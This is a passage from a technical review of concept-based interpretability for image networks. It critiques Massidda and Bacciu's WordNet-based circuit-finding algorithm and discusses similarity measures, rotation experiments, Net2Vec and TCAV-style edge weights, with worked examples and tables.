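Both tests support Massidda and Bacciu's choice among the WordNet measures. However, both concern what people mean by words and don't involve images. Neither test establishes a cut-off at which two concepts count as similar.

### Relations that an "is a" hierarchy leaves out

A wheel is a part of a car, not a kind of car, so the "is a" path between them runs through a very general common ancestor. If "wheel" has a probability of 1/5000, "car" 1/500 and that ancestor 1/10, the distance is ln 25,000 = 10.1 and the similarity is 0.10. This is below even the looser cut-off and barely higher than the similarity between "cat" and "roof".

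This is a serious limitation for an image network. A later unit could easily detect cars by combining earlier units for wheels, windows and headlights, but the procedure would find no direct link between any of those labels and "car". It might instead link a "car" unit to a "bicycle" unit that contributes nothing to it. A group built this way contains related kinds of things and can omit the units that the network combines to detect an object.

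WordNet records many parts, and Jiang and Conrath's measure can account for them through its factor for the type of link. They acknowledge that using only "is a" links discards potentially useful information. In Massidda and Bacciu's definition of a group, the similarity test is a condition that two concepts either meet or don't, so one could add "or a is a part of b" without changing the rest of the procedure. Part labels would also need synsets, since the published version attaches only Broden's object labels to WordNet.

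Snow and ski slopes are harder to connect. They belong together because they occur together, and a scene network is likely to learn that association, but snow is neither a kind of slope nor part of one in the way that a wheel is part of a car. Linguists call this broader kind of connection "relatedness", as opposed to similarity, and a list of kinds and parts covers only some of it.

### Wrong senses and unsuitable corpora

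Each label must be matched to the right WordNet synset before its similarity to other labels can be calculated. The clothing group contains jersey.n.03, a kind of shirt, but "jersey" can also mean a US state, an island, a fabric or a breed of cattle. A program that took the first sense would place the unit far from the other clothes, and one that took the cattle sense could group it with animals. Similarity measures for words, rather than concepts, often avoid choosing a sense by using the most similar pair of senses. This is risky for labelled units because it would make a jersey similar to both shirts and cows.

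Even after the right synset is chosen, its occurrences can't be counted directly in most corpora, which record words rather than senses. Jiang and Conrath describe two ways to estimate the count. Resnik counted every occurrence of a word in full for each of its senses, while Richardson and Smeaton divided each occurrence equally among them. Either method can be far off when one sense dominates.

Suppose a text has 50 mentions of birds for every 100,000 nouns, and one of the 50 is a crane. The distance between "crane" and "bird" is ln 50 = 3.91, and the similarity is 0.26. The text also has nine mentions of the machine called a crane. If a program mistakes these for birds, it counts 10 cranes among 59 birds. The similarity then rises to 0.56, and the miscount makes the crane seem a more typical bird.

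Texts in which people have marked the sense of each word avoid this problem, but there are fewer of them. The default counts in WordNet::Similarity, a widely used software package, come from one such collection, SemCor, which includes part of the Brown Corpus and Stephen Crane's novel *The Red Badge of Courage*. According to the documentation for the package's *semCorFreq.pl* program, the WordNet file with these counts is no longer officially supported and may be unreliable. Another program, *brownFreq.pl*, counts words in the full Brown Corpus, and users can choose either set of counts or supply their own.

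A novel about the American Civil War is a poor corpus for estimating how specific concepts such as "bandstand" or "washing machine" are. Many of Broden's rarer concepts may not occur in it at all, and their information content would then be undefined because it depends on the logarithm of zero. Programs can avoid this by smoothing, which means adding a small number to every count, but the information content of a rare concept then depends heavily on the size of that number. Without smoothing, Wn can return a similarity of zero for concepts that never occur. As the rule is written, this would apply even to two units that share the same unseen label. The problem is worst for the recall score, which tends to favour rare concepts.

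The choice of corpus can also move the similarity of ordinary concepts across a cut-off. If cats were mentioned a tenth as often and nothing else changed, "cat" would have a probability of 1/10,000 and "carnivore" 3.1/1000. The similarity of "cat" and "dog" would then fall from 0.48 to 0.26, close to the cut-off of 0.2. The groups were published without the name of a corpus, so another researcher could apply the same cut-offs and get different links.

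The share of Broden's images that show a cat, a dog or any carnivore could replace the word counts in the same formula. This would avoid the ambiguity of words, but the similarities would then depend on the probe dataset. Dogs, for example, are far more common in the Pascal images than in those from ADE.

### Taxonomies extracted from trained networks

Even a perfect measure of meaning would be a poor guide if networks organised their classes quite differently. Horta, Sobczyk and colleagues (2023) investigated this in *Semantic Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks by Taxonomy Extraction*. They built a hierarchy from the activations of a trained network and compared it with WordNet:

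1. Run test images through the network and record one value per neuron for each image. For a convolutional unit, this is the average of its activation map.
2. Calculate the rank correlation between every two neurons, including the output neurons for the classes, and connect those with a correlation above 0.3.
3. Turn each neuron in this graph into a vector, using a program that places neurons with similar connections close together.
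4. Merge the two closest clusters of vectors, and repeat until only one is left. The order of the mergers forms a tree.
5. Give the clusters names from WordNet, choosing the combination that fits best overall, and remove the clusters without a name.

Horta and colleagues scored the resulting taxonomy in two ways. The direct score considers only links between a concept and its immediate parent. If the network's taxonomy places "German shepherd" directly under "dog", the direct score counts the link as wrong because WordNet has "shepherd dog" in between. The transitive score counts it as correct, since a German shepherd is still a dog. Both are F1 scores computed over links instead of pixels.

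They also compared the class vectors directly with WordNet's path similarity. The ranges in the table cover two ways of calculating the vectors. The "hierarchy-aware" networks have extra branches that learn during training to predict broader groups. CIFAR-100 is a collection of small images in 100 classes.

| Images | Network | Correlation with WordNet | Direct F-score | Transitive F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
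| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16, untrained | not reported | 0.23–0.24 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 0.09–0.13 | 0.37–0.40 | 0.24–0.28 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 0.27–0.36 | 0.44–0.50 | 0.34–0.38 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, hierarchy-aware | 0.30–0.32 | 0.44–0.55 | 0.36–0.40 |
| ImageNet | VGG-16, untrained | not reported | 0.22 | 0.02–0.03 |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 0.44–0.45 | 0.44–0.47 | 0.34–0.41 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 0.43–0.54 | 0.48–0.50 | 0.40–0.41 |
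| ImageNet | ResNet-152, hierarchy-aware | 0.48–0.61 | 0.49–0.53 | 0.43–0.46 |

Training raises VGG-16's transitive score on ImageNet from almost nothing to between 0.34 and 0.41, although the training labels contained no hierarchy. But about half of the structure still disagrees with WordNet, and on CIFAR-100 VGG-16's vectors are barely related to WordNet.

The F-scores are probably somewhat too high, because each is the best result from several clustering methods and the naming step searches for the best fit with WordNet. This may be why even an untrained network gets a direct score of 0.22. Hierarchy-aware networks had better transitive scores than ordinary ones in the statistical tests, but the tests compare these different settings rather than many separately trained networks, so they are weak evidence about the architectures themselves.

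The results also don't show that the networks learned meanings. Animals that are close in WordNet often look alike, so a network that grouped its classes purely by appearance would also recover part of the hierarchy. For grouping units, this hardly matters where appearance and meaning coincide, as they do for most breeds of dog, but it does matter for whales and sharks, which look similar but aren't closely related. Horta and colleagues hope to score individual branches, which would show where WordNet is a reasonable guide. It would also help to repeat the study on scene networks, such as those of Massidda and Bacciu, and on hidden units instead of classes.

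### Similarity from text and image–text models

The main alternative to WordNet is an embedding, which represents each word or phrase as a vector. A program learns the vectors from large amounts of text, so that words used in similar contexts have vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of two concepts is the cosine similarity of their vectors. "Snow" and "ski slope" should have high similarity, and so should "wheel" and "car". This method doesn't require anyone to maintain a hierarchy or attach labels to it.

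Budanitsky and Hirst argue that similarity of context is not an adequate substitute for the semantic relatedness of words. For instance, "hot" and "cold" occur in much the same contexts, and a single vector for "crane" mixes the bird with the machine. According to Hirst's page at the University of Toronto, even a simple version of a later text-based method rivalled the WordNet measures at correcting real-word spelling errors. In *Evaluation of Taxonomic and Neural Embedding Methods for Calculating Semantic Similarity*, Yang and Yin (2022) still describe similarity calculation as a challenge, despite the progress of neural language models.

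In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) report that neurons in large language models matched human judgements of concept similarity more closely than word embeddings did, and that the models organise concepts in a way that reflects hierarchical relations, such as that between "animal" and "dog". A similarity measure based on these neurons might therefore capture some of the hierarchical information in WordNet without requiring a synset for every label.

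The vectors of image–text models such as CLIP and SigLIP also reflect what things look like. Comparing labels with these vectors could therefore place concepts that look similar, like whales and sharks, closer together than WordNet does. SemanticLens maps the units themselves into the space of such a model.

How closely such models agree with the network under study is an open question. Ramidi and Scharp (2026) argue in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* that independently trained embeddings of text, images and sound share an underlying geometry. If they are right, a text embedding could be a fair guide to which concepts an image network represents similarly. But even if the overall arrangement of concepts matched, the embedding could still be wrong about individual pairs, and the grouping procedure decides on pairs one at a time.

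Embeddings also have drawbacks for this procedure. A cosine is the same in both directions, so it can't show that "animal" is the broader concept, and it gives no rule for building an "animal" mask from "cat" and "dog". A high score also doesn't show whether one concept is a kind of the other, a part of it, or something that often appears with it. WordNet makes the reason for a link explicit, and a reader can look it up. Researchers could sensibly keep WordNet for the masks and use an embedding to propose additional links, such as the one between a wheel and a car, to test in the network.

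## Joining labelled units into groups across layers

The simplest groups consist of units with the same label, so forming them requires no hierarchy or similarity measure. Massidda and Bacciu's groups can also include units with different but related labels, as long as the units come from more than one layer.

### Units that share a label

Units often share labels. The 774 object detectors in the last convolutional layer of ResNet have only 84 labels, about nine units per label. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, which has 512 units, Bau and colleagues matched units to 93 concepts, an average of at most 5.5 units per concept. Concepts with more than one unit include "airplane" and "head".

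Zhou and colleagues tested whether ResNet-152 has more units for the objects it detects best. They averaged the IoU of all units with the same object label and compared this average with the number of units. The correlation was only 0.08, so the number of units explains less than 1% of the variation in average IoU. They also found that units with the same label can respond to objects that look different, much as each lamp unit in the earlier scene network responded most to a particular kind of lamp. The units in such a group may therefore detect different varieties of the object rather than duplicate one another.

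Wider layers have more distinct labels, but only up to a point. When Zhou and colleagues removed AlexNet's fully connected layers and widened its last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units, they found many more distinct concepts in that layer. Widening it further to 1,024 and 2,048 units made no significant difference, so most of the added units must have repeated an existing label or had none. They suggest that either AlexNet can't separate more concepts than this or recognising scenes doesn't require more.

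### Which concepts appear at which layer

A group can span several layers only if those layers have related labels. The next table gives Zhou and colleagues' counts of what people saw in the units of AlexNet, including only units whose descriptions passed the check by other workers.

| Kind of concept | 1st convolution | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
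| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Interpretable units | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| All units | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |

Between the first layer and the fifth, the share of units that respond to colours falls from 38% to 5%, while the share that respond to objects rises from 2% to 45%. The number of object units falls slightly between the fourth and fifth layers, but only because the fifth layer is smaller.

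VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers, and Bau and colleagues found the most parts in the 11th and the most objects in the 13th. The 11th layer matched 28 objects, 25 parts, 9 materials and 8 colours, and the 13th matched 51 objects and 22 parts. These figures count distinct concepts rather than units, so they aren't directly comparable with the table. Many of the "parts" are just halves of objects.

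The trend towards objects and scenes in later layers also holds for GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 trained on Places365, but it depends on the training task. Zhou and colleagues found that networks trained without human labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, had many texture units and few object units. A network trained to colour black-and-white pictures had almost no colour units, since it never received colours as input. Grouping units by object labels would yield little in any of these networks.

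The sequence from colours to parts to objects suggests that later units combine what earlier units detect. WordNet's "is a" links instead go from a particular kind of thing to a more general one, and these counts don't show whether "cat" and "dog" units tend to appear in earlier layers than "animal" units. Units for broader concepts do exist, such as unit 225 in a late layer of GoogLeNet, which fires on both horses and dogs.

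### The circuit-finding algorithm

Massidda and Bacciu represent the labelled units of several layers as nodes in a graph, with links between some of them. The algorithm works for single units and for directions. In the formulas, d is a unit or direction, c is a concept, and σ(d, c) is their alignment score, such as IoU or the recall score.

1. Score all units against all concepts and keep the pairs that score above a threshold τ. Each of these pairs is a node, and together they form the set Ψ = {(d, c) : σ(d, c) > τ}.
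2. Draw an edge from (d, c) to (d′, c′) if the two concepts are similar enough and d comes before d′ in the network. "Similar enough" means that their Jiang–Conrath similarity exceeds a second threshold, called t_δ.
3. Divide the graph into connected components. Two nodes belong to the same component if a path of edges leads from one to the other, however many nodes lie between them.
4. Discard components that contain only one node. The others are the circuits.

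Step 3 has to ignore the direction of the edges because every edge leads to a later part of the network, so no path that follows the edges can go from one node to another and back.

The meaning of "before" in step 2 isn't entirely clear. Massidda and Bacciu require that one direction "precedes" the other, which would allow an edge to skip layers, but elsewhere they describe the algorithm as clustering "consecutive" directions. If edges can only join neighbouring layers, there are fewer edges, and some circuits may split into smaller ones.

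Each node pairs a unit with a concept, so one unit can appear under several concepts. Unit 196 of ResNet-18, for example, has at least five labels under the recall score, including "bandstand" and "pavilion", so it would be at least five nodes. These nodes can't have edges to one another, because a unit doesn't come before itself. They may still join the same circuit through a unit in another layer, or end up in different circuits.

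Treating each pair of a unit and a concept as a separate node is useful for polysemantic units. If a unit responds to cats and cars, its "cat" node can join a circuit of animals and its "car" node a circuit of vehicles. If each node were a whole unit, the unit would merge the two circuits. However, the separate nodes still share the unit, so a test that sets the animal circuit to zero also removes part of the vehicle circuit.

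Units in the same layer have no direct edges, even if their labels are identical. Suppose a layer has fifteen "dog" units and no unit in any other layer has a sufficiently similar label. The algorithm then treats them as fifteen separate components and discards them all, so it can miss even an obvious group if all its units are in one layer.

### What an edge records

An edge shows that two units have similar labels and that one unit comes before the other, but not whether the earlier unit affects the later one. Massidda and Bacciu estimate that influence afterwards, and suggest doing so only for edges inside circuits because the calculation requires a lot of computing.

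If the labels of a "dog" unit and a "lamp" unit in the same layer were swapped, the similarities between labels and the order of the layers would stay the same, so the algorithm would find the same circuits with those two units in each other's places. Even if all the labels within each layer were shuffled, the circuits would have the same shapes and concepts.

The requirement that one unit comes before the other excludes very little, because every unit in an ordinary convolutional layer receives input from all units in the previous layer. Between two layers of 512 units each, 262,144 pairs meet the requirement, and which of them get an edge depends on how similar their labels are.

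Similar labels would be better evidence of a connection if networks tended to organise their units by meaning. One experiment suggests that appearance matters more. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and continued its training on Places365. In the last convolutional layer, 139 of the 256 units kept their concept. They sorted the other 117 by what the old and new concepts had in common:

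| Similarity between the old and new concept | Units |
|---|---|
| Shape | 47 |
| Texture | 31 |
| Colour | 18 |
| Type of object | 13 |
| No clear similarity | 8 |

Only 11% of these units moved to a similar type of object, while 82% moved to something with a similar shape, texture or colour. One unit switched from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. Two other dog units changed to horses and cows, which are also close to dogs in WordNet. This evidence is indirect because it concerns changes in single units during training, not connections between layers. Still, an algorithm that links units by the meaning of their labels would treat white dogs and waterfalls as unrelated.

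### How a chain of similar labels forms a circuit

Suppose three layers have one labelled unit each, with "cat" in the first, "dog" in the second and "animal" in the third. The similarity is 0.48 for "cat" and "dog", 0.62 for "dog" and "animal", and 0.43 for "cat" and "animal". (These values use the same invented probabilities as before for cats, dogs and carnivores, but 1/100 for "animal".) The table shows what happens at different similarity cut-offs if edges can skip layers.

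| Cut-off | Edges | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | cat–dog, dog–animal, cat–animal | one circuit of three |
| 0.45 | cat–dog, dog–animal | one circuit of three |
| 0.55 | dog–animal | one circuit of two, without "cat" |
| 0.65 | none | no circuit |

At a cut-off of 0.45, "cat" and "animal" are not similar enough for an edge, but both have an edge to "dog", so all three units form one circuit. Statisticians call this chaining, and it can occur whenever a single close neighbour is enough to join a group. A stricter rule could require every pair of concepts in a group to be similar enough, which would keep "cat" and "animal" in separate groups at this cut-off.

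Chaining makes a circuit depend on the labels in between. If Broden had no label for dogs, "cat" and "animal" would have no connection at 0.45 and there would be no circuit. A circuit also depends on which layers the units are in. If the "cat" and "dog" units were in the same layer, no edge could join them, and only "dog" and "animal" would form a circuit.

The two ends of a long chain can have very little in common. If every edge has a similarity above the cut-off t, its Jiang–Conrath distance is less than 1/t. The distance between the ends of a chain of k edges is then less than k/t, so their similarity is only certain to exceed t/k. (This assumes that each concept has a single parent.) With a cut-off of 0.2 and ten edges, this bound is 0.02, far less than the similarity of 0.08 between "cat" and "roof". Step 3 ignores the direction of the edges, so a chain can go back and forth between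 two layers and become long even when there are few layers.

Very general concepts could therefore join almost everything. Suppose "object" has a probability of 1/2 and "artifact", meaning anything people have made, 1/10. "Cat" and "roof" could then join through this chain:

| Edge | Distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| cat–animal | 2.30 | 0.43 |
| animal–object | 3.91 | 0.26 |
| object–artifact | 1.61 | 0.62 |
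| artifact–roof | 4.61 | 0.22 |

All four edges pass a cut-off of 0.2. But single units are unlikely to have the labels this chain needs, because "object" and "artifact" should cover too many pixels for a unit's small activation mask to pass either alignment threshold. Without "object", the chain breaks, because the similarity between "animal" and "artifact" is only 0.18.

Directions trained to detect a concept aren't limited to 0.5% of the pixels, so they could have such general labels. For these directions, the similarity cut-off has to prevent the chain. Massidda and Bacciu used a cut-off of 0.7 for their animal directions, which prevents it by excluding the edge from "animal" to "object".

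### The layers examined and the number of circuits

Massidda and Bacciu looked for circuits in the last layers of three networks trained on Places365:

| Network | Layers examined | Number of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | last two convolutional layers and all three fully connected layers | 5 |
| ResNet | last two residual blocks and the fully connected layer | 7 |
| DenseNet | last three dense blocks and the fully connected layer | 4 |

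A residual block adds its own input to the result of two convolutions. Massidda and Bacciu analysed each convolution and the sum separately, which gives three outputs per block. In a dense block, each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in the block. For these blocks, Massidda and Bacciu analysed only the final output.

These late layers suit a method that uses only object labels, but it still leaves out many units. In AlexNet's fourth convolutional layer, 131 of the 258 interpretable units respond to something other than an object, mostly textures. In the fifth layer, 80 of 194 do.

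Labels in the fully connected layers are also less informative, because a unit's activation mask there covers either the whole image or none of it. A unit labelled "dog" in one of these layers responds to pictures that contain dogs, but there is no way to tell whether it responds to the dog or to the room around it. Three of the five AlexNet layers are fully connected.

The number of circuits depends on the similarity cut-off. Massidda and Bacciu report that low cut-offs join all the pairs into one connected graph, while high ones leave few edges. Between these extremes, raising the cut-off can increase the number of circuits, for example by splitting a large circuit of animals into one for dogs and one for birds, or reduce it by removing the only edge in a circuit of two. If similarity is the inverse of distance, identical labels in different layers have infinite similarity, so some circuits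 remain even at the highest cut-off.

For ResNet-18, they compared the number of circuits under both alignment scores over a range of similarity cut-offs. They used a threshold of 0.04 for IoU and 0.2 for the recall score. These thresholds gave a similar number of aligned concepts, but the recall score produced more circuits. They plot the counts but do not give exact figures in the text.

One likely reason is that the recall score tends to give each unit more labels, as it does for unit 196. Two lists with the same number of distinct concepts can therefore contain very different numbers of unit–concept pairs, and more pairs allow more edges. The specialised concepts that the recall score favours may also form many small circuits instead of a few large ones, because fewer broad labels join them.

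A higher number of circuits doesn't show that the additional ones are "meaningful", though Massidda and Bacciu call them that and take the number as a reason to prefer the recall score. Dalal and colleagues point out that a label also has to account for how the unit responds to everything else. At most about 2% of unit 196's activity falls on bandstands, so including the unit in a circuit under that label is little evidence that the circuit detects bandstands.

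It would also help to know how many circuits to expect by chance. Suppose two layers have 100 labelled pairs each, all with randomly chosen concepts, and any two concepts have a 1% chance of being similar enough. Each pair has 100 possible partners in the other layer, so its probability of having at least one edge is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. About 127 of the 200 pairs would therefore end up in a circuit. The real percentage of similar concepts may differ from 1%, but researchers could easily calculate it for any cut-off. They would have to draw new concepts at random for the comparison, because rearranging the existing labels within a layer would not change the number of circuits.

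Even a network that has learned the right concepts may have few circuits of single units. Bau and colleagues rotated the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, replacing its 256 units with 256 random mixtures of them. The rotation preserved all the information in the layer, but the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the layers after such a rotation, the network's accuracy was 51.7%, compared with 51.9% when they retrained it without the rotation. Two almost equally accurate networks could therefore have very different numbers of circuits. Learned directions avoid this problem because the weights of a direction can undo the rotation.

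### Edges that follow from parent labels

Mask propagation adds parent concepts such as "carnivore" and "animal", which tend to be similar to the concepts below them. A single detector can therefore produce several nodes with similar labels.

For example, suppose a unit fires on 60% of the dog pixels and on no other animal. If dogs make up two thirds of the carnivore pixels and half of the animal pixels, the unit's recall score is 0.6 for "dog", 0.4 for "carnivore" and 0.3 for "animal". With a threshold of 0.2, it gets all three labels. A second unit in the next layer behaves the same way and gets the same labels.

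Without propagation, the circuit would have two nodes and one edge, from "dog" to "dog". With propagation, it has six nodes and nine possible edges. "Dog" and "carnivore" have a similarity of 1.44, "carnivore" and "animal" 1.09, and "dog" and "animal" 0.62. A cut-off of 0.7 therefore allows seven of the edges, and a cut-off of 0.2 allows all nine. The resulting circuit consists of two units that detect only dogs, although it looks like a small hierarchy of animals across two layers.

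Such edges could make up a large part of the published circuits, because many of the aligned concepts come from propagation. Massidda and Bacciu regard this as an advantage because it produces more associations, but their article doesn't compare the number of circuits with and without propagated concepts.

Some edges to a parent concept are not artefacts. If a later unit fires on both horses and dogs, as unit 225 in GoogLeNet does, a broader label describes it better than "dog". Its edge to an earlier dog unit may then reflect a real step from a particular animal to a more general concept. The stricter rule, which requires a parent label to have a higher IoU than any of its child labels, would keep this edge and remove most of those in the example.

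Learned directions make some circuits almost inevitable. Massidda and Bacciu train a separate direction for each concept in each layer. If the direction for "animal" passes the threshold in two layers that can share an edge, the two directions have identical labels and form a circuit. However, a direction must match its concept well to pass. The threshold for the animal group was an F1 score of 0.5, which corresponds to an IoU of 0.33.

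ResNet has another source of automatic edges. In its last block, each unit's activation is the sum of the new convolutions' output and the activation of the unit with the same number in the previous block. If unit 50 detects dogs in the previous block, unit 50 in the last block probably does too, unless the convolutions cancel the signal. The earlier unit does affect the later one, but the later unit may have just received a copy of the earlier one's output.

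### Replications and later uses

The circuits come from *Ontology-Driven Evaluation of Semantic Alignment Between Artificial Neurons and Visual Concepts* (Massidda, 2021), a master's thesis that Bacciu supervised at the University of Pisa. The university's catalogue has an abstract but lists the thesis itself as closed to readers. For the 2022 article, Massidda and Bacciu released their extended version of Broden and an early version of their software, *Bisturi*. In 2024, the software's page on rmassidda's GitHub account showed no official releases and no copies by other developers.

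There seems to be no independent replication of the algorithm, nor any later study that uses it. Ferreira dos Santos and Mileo (2024) have a related aim in *Towards Understanding Deep Representations in CNN*. They object that most explanations of image networks rely on low-level features such as pixels, whereas people think in concepts and the relations between them. They propose their own approach, which uses knowledge graphs to extract both from a network.

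The article doesn't specify the corpus or whether edges can skip layers, so a replication would need to try several corpora, with and without edges that skip layers.

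## Measuring how one concept's representation influences another

An edge in a circuit records that two labels are similar and that one layer comes before the other. Massidda and Bacciu calculated a weight for each edge to estimate whether the earlier concept affects the later one. They tested these weights on learned directions instead of single units, because directions matched their concepts more closely.

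### The rotation experiment

A layer can hold information about cats without having a cat unit. Suppose one unit has activation a, which is high on cats, and another has activation b, which is high on cars. A rotation can replace them with the mixtures (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. The first mixture fires on both cats and cars, so it is a poor match for either concept. The layer still holds the information about cats, because adding the two mixtures and dividing by √2 gives back a.

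When Zhou and colleagues randomly rotated AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the number of matched concepts fell sharply, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. This supports the explanation that units are interpretable because training tends to align concepts with individual units. If any direction in the layer were about as interpretable as any other, a random rotation should have left the number unchanged. The number of matched concepts also fell in ten further random rotations each of networks trained on Places365 and ImageNet.

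Once retrained, the network was almost as accurate with the rotation as without it. Ordinary training may also rotate a layer's axes. An AlexNet with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, had far fewer interpretable units than the standard version but slightly higher accuracy. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the rescaling makes such rotations easier.

These results show that single units detect concepts better than random mixtures of units do, but not whether a mixture chosen for a particular concept would do better still.

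### Learned combinations of units

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) start by arguing that at least some concepts must share units, because a layer usually has far fewer units than there are concepts a network needs to interpret a complex scene.

They compared single units with learned combinations of units in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, using two tasks. The first task was to locate a concept within an image. For each of 682 outlined concepts, they chose the unit with the highest IoU and also learned one weight per unit. At every location, they added up the weights of the units above their 0.5% thresholds and assigned the location to the concept if the sum was positive. The second task was to decide from each unit's average activation whether an image contained the concept. The table gives the percentage of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single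 unit on held-out images.

| Task | 1st convolution | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining the concept | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Recognising images that contain it | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

Fong and Vedaldi put the exceptions at around 10%, but the figure is 24% for outlining in the fifth layer. Most involve either concepts with few training images or objects that cover less than 1% of an image. A single unit is a combination in which all the other weights are zero, so these exceptions probably reflect training failures. They are weak evidence that one unit alone represents the concept.

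The outlining task also favours combinations for a reason unrelated to how the network stores concepts. Each unit fires on only 0.5% of all locations, but a combination can join the masks of many units. Five units that each cover a different fifth of a dog would together outline it perfectly, even if any one of them could have done so alone with a lower threshold. But the second task has no thresholds, and combinations still did at least as well as single units for 88% of concepts in the fifth layer.

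A subset of a layer's units is enough to detect a concept. When only the units with the largest weights were used, outlining worked best with 8 units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Recognising images took about 15 units for scenes and up to 50 for most other categories. Many units also help detect several concepts. Unit 66 in the fifth layer, for example, responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows.

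The learned weights show which concepts the network represents similarly. When the weights are trained to outline concepts, the direction for "dog" has a cosine similarity of 0.81 with "cat" and 0.73 with "horse". When they are trained to recognise whole images, the closest neighbours of "dog" are "muzzle" (0.73) and "paw" (0.65). Directions trained on outlines therefore seem to fit an "is a" hierarchy somewhat better, while those trained on whole images reflect parts and surroundings.

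### Learning a direction for a concept

Massidda and Bacciu also learn one weight per unit, but they don't threshold each unit's activations first. At every location, they multiply each unit's activation by its weight, then add up the products and a constant called the bias. The direction fires where the result is positive. For example, with activations of 2, 1 and 0, weights of 0.5, 1 and −2, and a bias of −1, the result is 1 + 1 + 0 − 1 = 1, so the direction fires.

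They train each direction as follows:

1. Take a sample of Broden's images and split it into training and validation images in the ratio 4 to 1.
2. Shrink each concept mask to the size of the layer's activation maps, giving every cell the label of the nearest pixel.
3. Adjust the weights so that the direction fires on the labelled cells of the training images and nowhere else.
4. Calculate the direction's F1 score on the validation images.

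Most cells don't show the concept, so a direction that never fires would be right almost everywhere. Massidda and Bacciu counter this in two ways. They weight the images according to how likely a draw is to include the concept, and they train with the focal loss, which reduces the penalty for cells the classifier already gets right. If p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct answer, the focal loss is

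−(1 − p)^γ · ln p

With γ = 2, a common setting, a cell with p = 0.9 receives 1% of its usual penalty, while a cell with p = 0.1 receives 81%. The many easy background cells therefore no longer dominate training.

The F1 score guards against the same problem. If cats cover 1% of the cells, a direction that never fires is 99% accurate, but its F1 is 0.

### TCAV

To measure influence, Massidda and Bacciu adapted TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors"), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, developed to test whether a concept affects a network's predictions. For the concept "striped" and the class "zebra", it works as follows:

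1. Collect photographs of striped things and a set of random images.
2. Run both sets through the network, record the activations of one layer and train a linear classifier to tell the sets apart. The classifier's weights are the direction for "striped".
3. For every zebra image, calculate how fast the network's score for "zebra" rises when the layer's activations move a tiny step in that direction. This is the directional derivative, ∇h · v, where h is the score as a function of the activations and v is the direction.
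4. Calculate the share of zebra images for which the derivative is positive. This is the TCAV score.
5. Repeat the procedure with other random images, typically 500 times, and discard the result unless the scores differ significantly from 0.5.

The last step is necessary because a classifier always produces some direction, even for a meaningless set of images. In one layer of GoogLeNet, for instance, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the significance test.

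Kim and colleagues checked TCAV on networks whose behaviour they could measure independently. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them, and made a different proportion of the captions unreliable for each network. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to see how much each one relied on the picture. For cabs, all four relied more on the picture than on the caption. For cucumbers, which one a network relied on more depended on how reliable its captions had been. The TCAV scores closely matched both results. This is good evidence that TCAV can separate two very different concepts, but a caption and a cab are much easier to tell apart than "animal" and "vertebrate".

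### From class scores to hidden directions

TCAV measures the effect of a hidden direction on a class score. Massidda and Bacciu replace the class score with the activation map of a second direction in a later layer. Take an edge from "cat" to "animal". They add a tiny amount of the cat direction at every location of the earlier layer and calculate whether the animal direction's activation rises or falls at each location of the later one. They then count only the locations that people labelled as animals:

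edge weight = (labelled locations with a positive derivative / all labelled locations) − 0.5

The weight ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. It is positive if the earlier direction raises the later one at more than half of the labelled locations. As with IoU, objects shown close up count more than distant ones.

The derivative can change sign from one location to another because of the rectifier (ReLU), which sets negative values to zero between layers. A unit at zero doesn't pass on a small change, so the units that carry the influence differ from image to image. If only a convolution joined the two layers, the derivative would have the same sign everywhere except near the image's borders, and the weight would always be close to one of its two extremes.

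### The animal circuit in ResNet-18

Massidda and Bacciu publish six weights from a circuit of 16 learned directions for six animal concepts. The rows below are concepts in the earlier layer and the columns are concepts in the later one. The percentages are the shares of labelled locations with a positive derivative. ("Placental" covers all mammals except marsupials and egg-laying species.)

| Earlier concept | Weight to "animal" | Share | Weight to "placental" | Share |
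|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 0.114 | 61.4% | 0.210 | 71.0% |
| vertebrate | 0.358 | 85.8% | 0.368 | 86.8% |
| placental | 0.061 | 56.1% | 0.259 | 75.9% |

The highest weight, 0.368, means that a small step in the "vertebrate" direction raises the "placental" direction at 86.8% of the locations labelled as placentals.

The later layer is *layer4.1.conv2* in the published table's caption but *layer4.2.conv2* in its header. The caption is almost certainly right, because Massidda and Bacciu elsewhere identify *layer4.1* as the last residual block of ResNet-18, so there is no *layer4.2*. The weights therefore describe the step from the first to the second convolution within one block.

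All six weights are positive, and Massidda and Bacciu report that the weights were consistently positive in other circuits too. But their sizes are hard to explain by the concepts' meanings. "Vertebrate" has a much stronger effect on the later "animal" direction than the earlier "animal" direction does. "Placental" raises "animal" at only 56.1% of the locations, although every placental is an animal. Most animals that people photograph are vertebrates, so the masks for "animal" and "vertebrate" are probably almost identical, and the difference between their weights may depend largely on which of many suitable directions training happened to find. This is plausible because Ramaswamy and colleagues found that two image collections gave nearly unrelated directions for the same concept. Retraining each direction several times, as TCAV does, would show how much the weights vary.

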